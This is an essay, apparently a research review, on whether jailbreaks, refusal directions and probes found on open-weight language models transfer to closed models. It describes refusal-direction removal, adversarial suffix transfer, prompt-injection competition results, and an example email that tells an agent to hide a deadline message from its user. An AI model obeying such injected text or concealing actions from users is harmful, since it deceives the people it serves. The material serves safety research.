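# Do red-teaming findings on open models carry over to closed models through shared representations?

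## What it means for a finding to carry over

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before someone with worse intentions does. Researchers do much of this work on open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. This lets them record every number the model computes while producing an answer, change some of those numbers, and see how the answer changes. Most people, however, use closed models, which are available only through the maker's product or programming interface and return little besides text. It is hard to test whether a finding from an open-weight model also holds in a closed one, because nobody outside the company can inspect the closed model's internals.

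Some closed models return token probabilities along with the text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get the log-probability of the chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives. This access is becoming less common. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) excludes the Claude and GPT-5 families from a comparison of open and closed models because neither gives users log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had.

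### What researchers find inside an open-weight model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. It holds a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates the list by adding its output to those numbers. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, which researchers can add to a hidden state or remove from it. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as such directions.

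The best-known case concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones, at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Each difference was a candidate for the model's refusal direction. They chose the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else.

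As a toy example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and harmful requests average (5, 2) while harmless ones average (1, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 0). Adding it to a harmless request at (1, 3) gives (5, 3), whose first number matches the harmful average. Removing the direction deletes the part of a hidden state x that lies along it: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. A harmful request at (5, 1) becomes (0, 1), and since every request now has 0 as its first number, that number no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

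Real models behaved much like the toy. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states of Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction lowered refusal of harmful requests in all 13 open-weight models they tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Changing behaviour by adding or removing a direction is called steering. A probe is a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts, say, whether a request is harmful, without changing the model's behaviour.

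Later work suggests that describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a more relevant 2025 result by Zhao and colleagues. They extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed that some jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give an answer its safety training should prevent) suppress refusal while the hidden states still represent the request as harmful. A probe for harm might therefore keep working when refusal has failed.

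### Four kinds of finding

Red-teaming an open-weight model can produce a jailbreak prompt, a steering direction, a probe, or an explanation of why the model answered as it did. Researchers make the finding on a source model and carry it over to a target model. Each kind of finding needs different access to the target, which is one reason not to treat them alike, as people tend to do when they ask whether "findings transfer". A jailbreak prompt is only text, which any chatbot accepts. A probe needs to read the target's hidden states, and steering needs to overwrite them. The access needed to test an explanation depends on what it claims. One can test whether a particular sentence in the prompt tipped the answer by deleting it and checking how the probabilities change, which some closed models allow. Testing a claim about the model's internal workings requires access to its internals.

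In practice, one kind of finding can also carry over without another. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained a probe on one open-weight model to predict whether that model would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When they deleted the part of the hidden states that best predicted correctness, between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the protocol. The models shared some information about correctness, but it had very little effect on their answers. If safety information behaves the same way, a probe could carry over between two models even though steering along the same direction did nothing in either. Explanations can fail to carry over for a different reason. Chlenski and colleagues found that when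 models give the same answer, the part of the input that led to it often differs.

### Three ways of carrying a finding

The simplest way to test whether a finding carries over is to reuse it unchanged on the second model. This is the natural test for prompts, but it usually makes no sense for directions, because the two models' hidden states can have different lengths. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the 500th number to mean the same thing in both.

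Even very similar models can have the same mechanism in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines four sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, each trained from nine random seeds on the same data. Trott looked for attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads tended to emerge at about the same time, roughly 1,000 steps into training, but their position in the network varied considerably. Trott also argues that "the same mechanism" can mean components that do the same job, sit at similar depth, appear at a similar time in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy matching regions of the models' internal geometry. For red-teaming, the components should at least do the same job, and often that is enough.

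A second approach is to translate a direction or probe from the source model to the target. Researchers run both models on the same prompts, record their hidden states, and fit a function, usually linear, that maps the source's hidden states to the target's. They then apply this map to the direction or probe and test the result in the target. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this with a refusal direction among eleven open-weight models.

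Researchers can also repeat the method from scratch in the target model, as Arditi and colleagues did for each of their 13 models. The method then carries over, along with the general claim that models of this type have a refusal direction. This is weaker evidence of shared representations than a successful map between models would be, because all 13 models could have a refusal direction without any simple function converting one model's direction into another's.

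Fitting a map and repeating the recipe both require the target's hidden states. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that closed models do not provide these, and that anyone who has them can find the refusal direction in the target directly. An outsider can therefore test closed models only with prompts and, where the interface returns probabilities, with explanations about the input. Any claim about probes and directions in closed models has to rest on experiments between open-weight models, with one standing in for the closed model.

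### Why anyone expects this to work

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for expecting different models to have similar representations. It holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with texts and images as the shadows and reality as what casts them. Two models' representations are alike to the extent that they place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, even if the numbers themselves differ.

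Huh and colleagues give three reasons why bigger, more general models should become more alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow, which steers large models away from complicated solutions that other models don't share. As evidence, they showed that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, and that the representations of language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with those of vision models.

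*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that its case for convergence falls short of proof. The mathematical argument assumes that a text or an image preserves all the information about the event behind it, which real captions do not. Agreement between language and vision models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent overall convergence disappears after correcting for model size, while agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remains.

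Two language models trained on similar internet text could well be closer to each other than either is to a vision model, so the 0.16 probably understates how similar chatbots are to each other. A more serious worry is that the hypothesis is about representing the world, while refusal is a policy that a developer trains into a model. None of the three pressures means that two companies will train that policy in the same way. Whether a request is harmful is closer to a fact about the world that any good model of human text would learn, so on this reasoning a harm probe should carry over more readily than a refusal direction.

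### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for carrying red-teaming findings from open-weight to closed models runs like this:

1. Different models represent inputs alike.
2. The weakness, or the safety mechanism, lies in the part that is alike.
3. The closed model is alike in that part too.
4. So the finding carries over to the closed model.

Similarity scores are evidence about premise 1, and so is the success of fitted maps on prompts not used to fit them. Similarity can differ between earlier and later layers. Usama and Chang compared 14 models from eight families using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. The average score was 0.875 before that point, as the models took in the question, and 0.274 after it, as they worked out an answer.

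Premise 2 is therefore the main concern. Similarity scores cannot support it, and neither can an accurate probe, since a model may hold information it barely uses. Supporting it requires showing that changing the shared part changes the behaviour, and that an equally large change in a random direction has less effect. Refusal could fall on either side of the divide that Usama and Chang found. It is a decision about output, where their models diverged, but Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction before the first word of the reply. The 0.274 figure also comes from science, mathematics and common-sense problems, and results might differ for harmful requests.

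Outsiders have only indirect evidence for premise 3, such as whether two models give similar answers with similar confidence, and whether both react alike when someone deletes part of the prompt. Beyond that, they are generalising from a sample of open-weight models, which are the ones that companies and laboratories chose to release. Trott notes that the field has no settled idea of what a representative sample of language models would be.

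Researchers can test whether a prompt, at least, carries over by sending it to the closed model, without first establishing that the two models share representations. But a success does not show that shared representations were the reason. The two models may have learned from similar safety data, or the prompt may work on almost any model. Better evidence comes from studies that first measure how similar the models' representations are and then test whether that similarity predicts which findings transfer.

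### A closed product is a model plus filters and routing

A prompt sent to a closed model usually also passes through separate safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected security partners. The two share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs. When a classifier flagged a request or output, the system blocked the request and sent it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A prompt that exploits a weakness in the shared model could therefore work in Mythos 5 but be blocked in Fable 5.

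OpenAI layers its defences in a similar way. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and a stricter refusal policy for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. Some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations, so they are probes in commercial use. Because the refusal policy varies by account, the same prompt may succeed from one account and fail from another. OpenAI's own jailbreak figures often leave out some of these layers. The tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, ran on the main model without production safeguards and, according to the card, measured only one layer of the defence.

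Filters can also change while the model's name stays the same, so a transfer rate measured on a closed product should be reported with the date of the test. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update in the other direction, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%.

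Even with an open-weight model, an attack's success can depend heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Meta's Llama-2 7B so that it could no longer represent its refusal direction. After the edit, 22.6% of harmful requests succeeded with the default system prompt and 79.9% succeeded without it. A researcher can run an open-weight model both ways and see the difference.

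A tester of a closed product often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, or whether an answer came from a substitute model. Fable 5 initially altered its responses to suspected distillation (training another model on its answers) without any notice to the user. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers objected that such hidden changes could distort evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible.

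## The same attack prompts tried on open and closed models

Researchers have been trying attack prompts from open-weight models on closed ones since at least 2023, with success rates from 0% to 90%. Much of that variation comes from how hard each model is to attack, so the results are difficult to interpret as evidence about shared representations.

### Early claims of universal transfer

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched automatically for strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, get a model to comply. The search requires access to a model's internals, so they ran it on open-weight models, mainly Vicuna 7B and 13B. They then added the strings to 388 requests and sent the results to closed models. Without a string, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests, GPT-4 with 8.0%, and Google's PaLM-2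 and two Claude models with none. With four strings to try on each request, the rates rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 47.9% for Claude 1 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude 2. Single strings did worse, and the better of two made on Vicuna alone reached about 34% on each GPT model and 2.6% on Claude 1.

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna, one of the source models used to find the attacks, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and was therefore something like a copy of it. They also saw signs that part of each attack was specific to its source models. Success on closed models rose during the first half of the search for attack strings, then fell as the search kept fitting the strings to the source models.

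In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade and colleagues tested adversarial strings on 13 open-weight models and found that they transferred inconsistently. The results depended a lot on how developers had made each model safe. Models trained by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, were extremely hard to jailbreak, while models made safe by fine-tuning on example answers were less robust.

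The two papers' results differ less than their titles suggest, since Zou and colleagues had found almost no transfer to Claude 2. In both papers, an attack could have failed to transfer because the target model was unlike the source model, or just because the target was hard to attack.

### A competition with 13 models

More detailed evidence comes from a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, March 2026). Nine of the models were closed, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon. The other four were open-weight: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL 235B and Meta's SecAlign 70B.

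The participants used indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent would read while working for a user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

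Prompt injection exploits a different weakness from a jailbreak. The agent fails to separate its user's instructions from other text it reads, and the harmful action may be one it would take without hesitation if the user asked. So if injections transfer between models, that is evidence of a shared weakness, but only weak evidence about whether the models share a refusal direction.

About 3% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To measure transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others, except that models unable to read images skipped the scenarios that required it. Part of the resulting matrix looks like this:

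| Attacks found on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the most robust models usually worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was rare. About 67 of the attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those had already worked on Opus 4.5 before, so attacks from the other 12 models succeeded at most about 45 times in 2,635 attempts (1.7%).

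Being closed did not in itself protect a model. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier was vulnerable to 51% of all the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 45%, close to the 53% for the open-weight Qwen3 VL. But many attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL failed on Opus 4.5. The organisers also released 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL but on no closed model.

### Similarity or robustness?

At least 44% of the attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked on Qwen3 VL, but 0% of those found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Similar representations alone cannot explain this difference. Similarity scores such as CKA are symmetric, so if similarity were the whole explanation, attacks should transfer about equally well in both directions.

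Differences in robustness can explain why attacks transfer more readily from Opus 4.5 to Qwen3 VL than the other way. Suppose that every attack has a strength, every model has a threshold, and an attack succeeds when its strength exceeds the threshold. If Qwen has a threshold of 2 and Opus has a threshold of 8, any attack that breaks Opus will also break Qwen, but an attack with a strength of 3 will break Qwen and fail on Opus.

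This toy model predicts that every attack that works on Opus will also work on every easier model, but the actual rates were 44% to 81%. Chance probably explains much of the shortfall, because an attack often fails the second time even on the model it came from, and the organisers ran each one only once per target.

The toy model assumes that the same attacks are strong against every model, which is a kind of shared weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found some direct evidence of such a weakness. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers suggest that the common cause lies in how developers train models to follow instructions. That is plausible, but models could share this weakness without having similar hidden states.

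One can put the two explanations into a single equation. Let pᵢⱼ be the success rate on model j of attacks found on model i, and suppose that

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ + bⱼ + c·sᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the strength of attacks found on model i, bⱼ is how easy model j is to attack, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two models. If similarity helps transfer, c is positive. Subtracting the same equation for transfer from j to i cancels the similarity term, because sᵢⱼ equals sⱼᵢ, and leaves (aᵢ + bⱼ) − (aⱼ + bᵢ). So the asymmetry in the matrix shows that robustness matters, but is no evidence either way about c. Estimating c would require checking whether attacks transfer better between similar models, in both directions, than the models' robustness predicts. That requires similarity scores, which nobody outside the companies can compute for the nine closed models. The four open-weight models provide only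 12 ordered pairs.

The matrix offers one hint that attacks transfer better within a model family. Attacks found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic makes both. However, Sonnet was also among the hardest models to break, so attacks that worked on it should have been unusually strong. Attacks found on Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, succeeded at most 10% of the time on Opus.

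The contrast between Opus and Qwen may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the two sets of attacks come from different scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the competition's 37 main scenarios. Qwen's 276 attacks, limited to nine per scenario, must cover at least 31 scenarios, so many of them come from scenarios in which nobody broke Opus. Opus's attacks may come disproportionately from scenarios in which every model is easy to break. Comparing attacks from the same scenarios would be fairer.

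Participants could also develop an attack on one model and adapt it for another, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the transfer rates. If some of the 44 attacks on Opus began as attacks on easier models, their success on those models is unsurprising. None of this seems likely to reverse the asymmetry, but I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

### Transfer within model families

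A smaller experiment from June 2026 compared related and unrelated models more directly. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used an automatic search like that of Zou and colleagues to optimise prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They then tried the injections on seven other models in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks, keeping only task pairs and search runs that had produced some success on Qwen3-4B.

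Injections built to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the source model, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B, 29.6% on Qwen3-235B and 22.3% on a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering. Injections tailored to one task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and between 21.7% and 24.7% on the other three Qwen models. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate on a closed model was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

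Hofer and colleagues conclude that these attacks are largely specific to a model family, but robustness could explain part of the gap. The three models below 2% come from the GPT and Claude families, which were also hard to break in the competition. Even the injections that Hofer and colleagues developed directly against GPT-5, using a method that had worked better on Qwen3-4B, succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, which is not far above the rate for reused injections.

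Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to explain this way. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to nearly as many of the competition's attacks as Qwen3 VL did. If Flash is about as vulnerable as Pro, and robustness alone explained the results, Flash's rate would be much closer to the Qwen models' rates than 7.7% is. Something specific to the Qwen family probably helped, but not necessarily similar hidden states. The Qwen3 models also split text into tokens the same way, which could matter a good deal for optimised text that looks like gibberish to a person.

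Clearer evidence of a family effect comes from readable, conversational jailbreaks. Rodríguez Béjar, Cortés-Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, found attacks on four open-weight models and replayed them on the other three. Two of the models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, come from OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of attacks that drew a seriously harmful answer, meaning at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 5:

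| Attacks found on | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

The two OpenAI models show the same asymmetry as the competition. 72% of attacks carried over from gpt-oss-120B to the smaller gpt-oss-20B, and 24% carried over in the other direction. But differences in robustness cannot explain the whole table, because then the easier of two targets would be easier for attacks from any source. Attacks found on Qwen3 8B succeeded more often on Llama 3.1 70B (64%) than on gpt-oss-20B (16%), which suggests that Llama is the easier target. Yet attacks found on gpt-oss-120B succeeded more often on gpt-oss-20B (72%) than on Llama (46%). Being related to gpt-oss-120B seems to have made gpt-oss-20B more vulnerable to attacks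 found on that model.

That relationship involves more than representations, since models from one maker are likely to share training data and safety training. The judge was also gpt-oss-120B, so its standard for a harmful answer may have affected which attacks counted.

### Closed models with an open relative

The gpt-oss models are useful here because OpenAI also makes closed models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took the 40 attacks that had drawn the most harmful answers from gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five closed models. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5, 70% on Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

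These rates are high for three of the five models, so an open-weight model can be a productive place to look for jailbreaks that work on closed ones. They do not show that attacks transfer better between models from the same maker, because GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had equal rates. The equal rates could still mask such an effect if GPT-5 is generally more robust than Gemini. Testing this would require attacks found on an unrelated source model of similar strength, to see whether GPT-5 resists them better than Gemini does.

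Some closed products are much more closely related to an open model, because a company built them by fine-tuning an open-weight model (training it further on its own data). Replit and Phind, which make coding tools, have said publicly that they did this. Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) simulated this in *One Leak Away* by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B Chat on five datasets and treating the resulting models as closed. Attacks they developed on the original model carried over to the fine-tuned versions 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for attacks developed on five other open-weight models.

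A close relationship between source and target clearly mattered here. The robustness of the targets cannot explain this difference, because the targets were the same in every case. Weak attacks are not a good explanation either, at least for Llama-3 8B, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, because attacks developed on those models carried over to their own fine-tuned versions at average rates of 51% to 87%.

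The models had to be very closely related, however. Attacks from Llama-2 13B, a larger model from the same family and one of the unsuccessful sources, worked only 1% to 4% of the time. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's parameters, while Llama-2 13B has its own. The result therefore supports carrying findings from a parent to its fine-tuned descendants, but offers little support for the idea that separately trained models converge enough to share attacks of this kind.

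Tan and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the hidden states of the original model, Llama-2 7B Chat, to predict which attack prompts would carry over to its fine-tuned versions. It was over 80% accurate. They reached the 54% to 69% by using the probe's direction to guide their search for new attacks. With the search method of Zou and colleagues, the average was 24.4%. Two nonlinear classifiers separated the prompts about as accurately as the best linear one, but attacks developed with them carried over only 2% to 3% of the time. As with Usama and Chang's probe for correct answers, accurate prediction did not guarantee control over behaviour.

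Tan and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data only partly removed inherited weaknesses in one of their fine-tuned models. With up to 2,000 examples added, the transfer rate fell from nearly 60% but stayed above 42%. The models were the researchers' own and lacked the system prompts and filters that a commercial product may add.

### Failures that come from filters

Such filters can make a transfer fail even when the source and target are the same model, as they are with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The hidden states of the two should match exactly on the same input, but if Fable 5's classifiers caught a prompt that works on Mythos 5, a tester would record a failed transfer. If the substitute model, Claude Opus 4.8, then complied with the prompt, a careless tester might record a success for Fable 5.

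In 2023, Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen prompts before the model saw them, while the API did not. They thought this might have lowered their success rate on Claude. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch such filters off. The failures in their competition are therefore better evidence about the models themselves, but weaker evidence about what an attacker would face in a finished product.

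Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent their attacks through public APIs and assumed no knowledge of the defences behind them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 26 of the 40 attacks outright, though some of those refusals may have come from a separate safeguard rather than the model's training.

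## How similarity between models is scored, and what the scores miss

Testing whether findings transfer better between similar models requires a measure of how similar two models are. Researchers mostly use CKA or neighbour overlap. For both measures, they run the two models on the same inputs, say 1,000 sentences, and record one hidden state per sentence from a chosen layer of each model. They then compare how the two models arrange the sentences relative to one another, so one model's hidden states can be longer than the other's.

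### CKA and neighbour overlap

For CKA (centered kernel alignment), put the first model's hidden states in a table X, with one row per sentence, and the second model's in a table Y. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the pairs of sentences that lie far from the average in the same direction in one model also do so in the other.

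For neighbour overlap, list the k sentences closest to sentence i in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and take the average share that the lists have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that, on average, three of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The score doesn't depend on how far away those neighbours are.

The scores can disagree about the same models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cardenas Piepereit, 2026) compared three models that read text from left to right, as most chatbots do, with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. CKA was consistently higher between pairs of the three than between any of them and FLAN-T5, but neighbour overlap did not separate these two kinds of pairs.

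### Why a perfect score is not enough

Suppose each hidden state in model A is two numbers, with harmful requests at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and harmless ones at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Its refusal direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average, (6, 0). Model B has the same four points rotated by 90 degrees, so its harmful requests are at (−1, 3) and (1, 3), its harmless ones are at (−1, −3) and (1, −3), and its refusal direction is (0, 6).

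The non-zero entries are 36 and 4 in XᵀX, 4 and 36 in YᵀY, and 36 and −4 in XᵀY. CKA is therefore (36² + 4²) / (√(36² + 4²) · √(36² + 4²)) = 1. Each request has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so neighbour overlap with k = 1 is also 1. But A's refusal direction does not work in B. Adding (6, 0) to the harmless request at (1, −3) gives (7, −3), which is no closer to the harmful side. Rotating the direction by 90 degrees gives (0, 6), and adding that instead moves the request to (1, 3), where one of the harmful requests lies.

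Two models can also score low on similarity even when a refusal direction carries over between them. Model C matches model A except that the second number is four times as large, which puts harmful requests at (3, 4) and (3, −4) and harmless ones at (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). CKA between A and C is only 0.58, and neighbour overlap is 0 because each request's nearest neighbour in C is of the opposite kind. But C's refusal direction is (6, 0), the same as A's, so A's direction works in C without any change.

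Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that rotating a language model's hidden states leaves its output unchanged if its weights are adjusted to compensate. Every model therefore has countless rotated versions that produce identical text, and two separate training runs have little reason to arrive at the same one.

Murphy and Brostow also tested whether real models differ by roughly a rotation. Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, chance-corrected CKA for the hidden states of common words averaged 0.76 in late layers. For 56 pairs, they then studied directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words into the second model. Each carried direction also shifted the probabilities of thousands of other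 words. These shifts correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those from the second model's own direction, about 92% of what the best linear map achieved. The correlation vanished when they fitted the rotation on mismatched words.

So similar geometry can help transfer directions between models, provided that someone fits the map. These were base models, with no chat training, and the directions stood for single words, so the result is little evidence about refusal.

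### Correcting for width and depth

Raw scores tend to be higher for larger models even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues attribute this partly to width, the length of the hidden states. If the hidden states are random numbers, the expected CKA grows roughly with d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. For neighbour overlap, the chance level with k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

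Their correction estimates the chance level by shuffling:

1. Compute the score s as usual.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that its hidden state for each input lines up with the other model's hidden state for a random input. Recompute the score, and repeat at least 200 times.
3. Sort the shuffled scores together with s, and find the value q at the 95th percentile.
4. The corrected score is (s − q) / (1 − q), or 0 if s is below q.

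For example, suppose two large models have a raw score of 0.6 and q is 0.5, while two small models have a raw score of 0.5 and q is 0.1. The corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.44, so the small models are more alike.

Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond. They often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models allow 1,024 comparisons and two 80-layer models allow 6,400, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers, recompute every comparison and keep the highest score. They repeat this many times and take q from the scores they kept.

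They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no agreement after correction, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs were close together but not in how close they were.

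### What exactly converges?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that depends only on which inputs are related. For each model, it joins all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree), then measures the share of links that two models have in common.

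This share generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did, on the same 204 pairs and with the same correction for width and depth. The two measures correlated at 0.97.

They then gave shared links less weight when the models disagreed about their length. The weight of a link is

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models, after dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile, and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If a link is 10% longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost 0 when τ is 0.01. The average scores fell as follows, as a percentage of the scores without weights:

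| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues acknowledge that some fall in the scores was inevitable, because a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The scores also rose less with model size as the tolerance became stricter, which is better evidence for their conclusion that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

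A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenged both papers. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs but showed no clear trend with model size.

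Shi and colleagues object to how Gröger and colleagues correct for depth. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and is higher where the hidden states vary in more independent directions. When researchers correct the highest score over all layers, the size of the correction depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the real score peaked. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, although there were only three model sizes. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in CKA kept its sign after correction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

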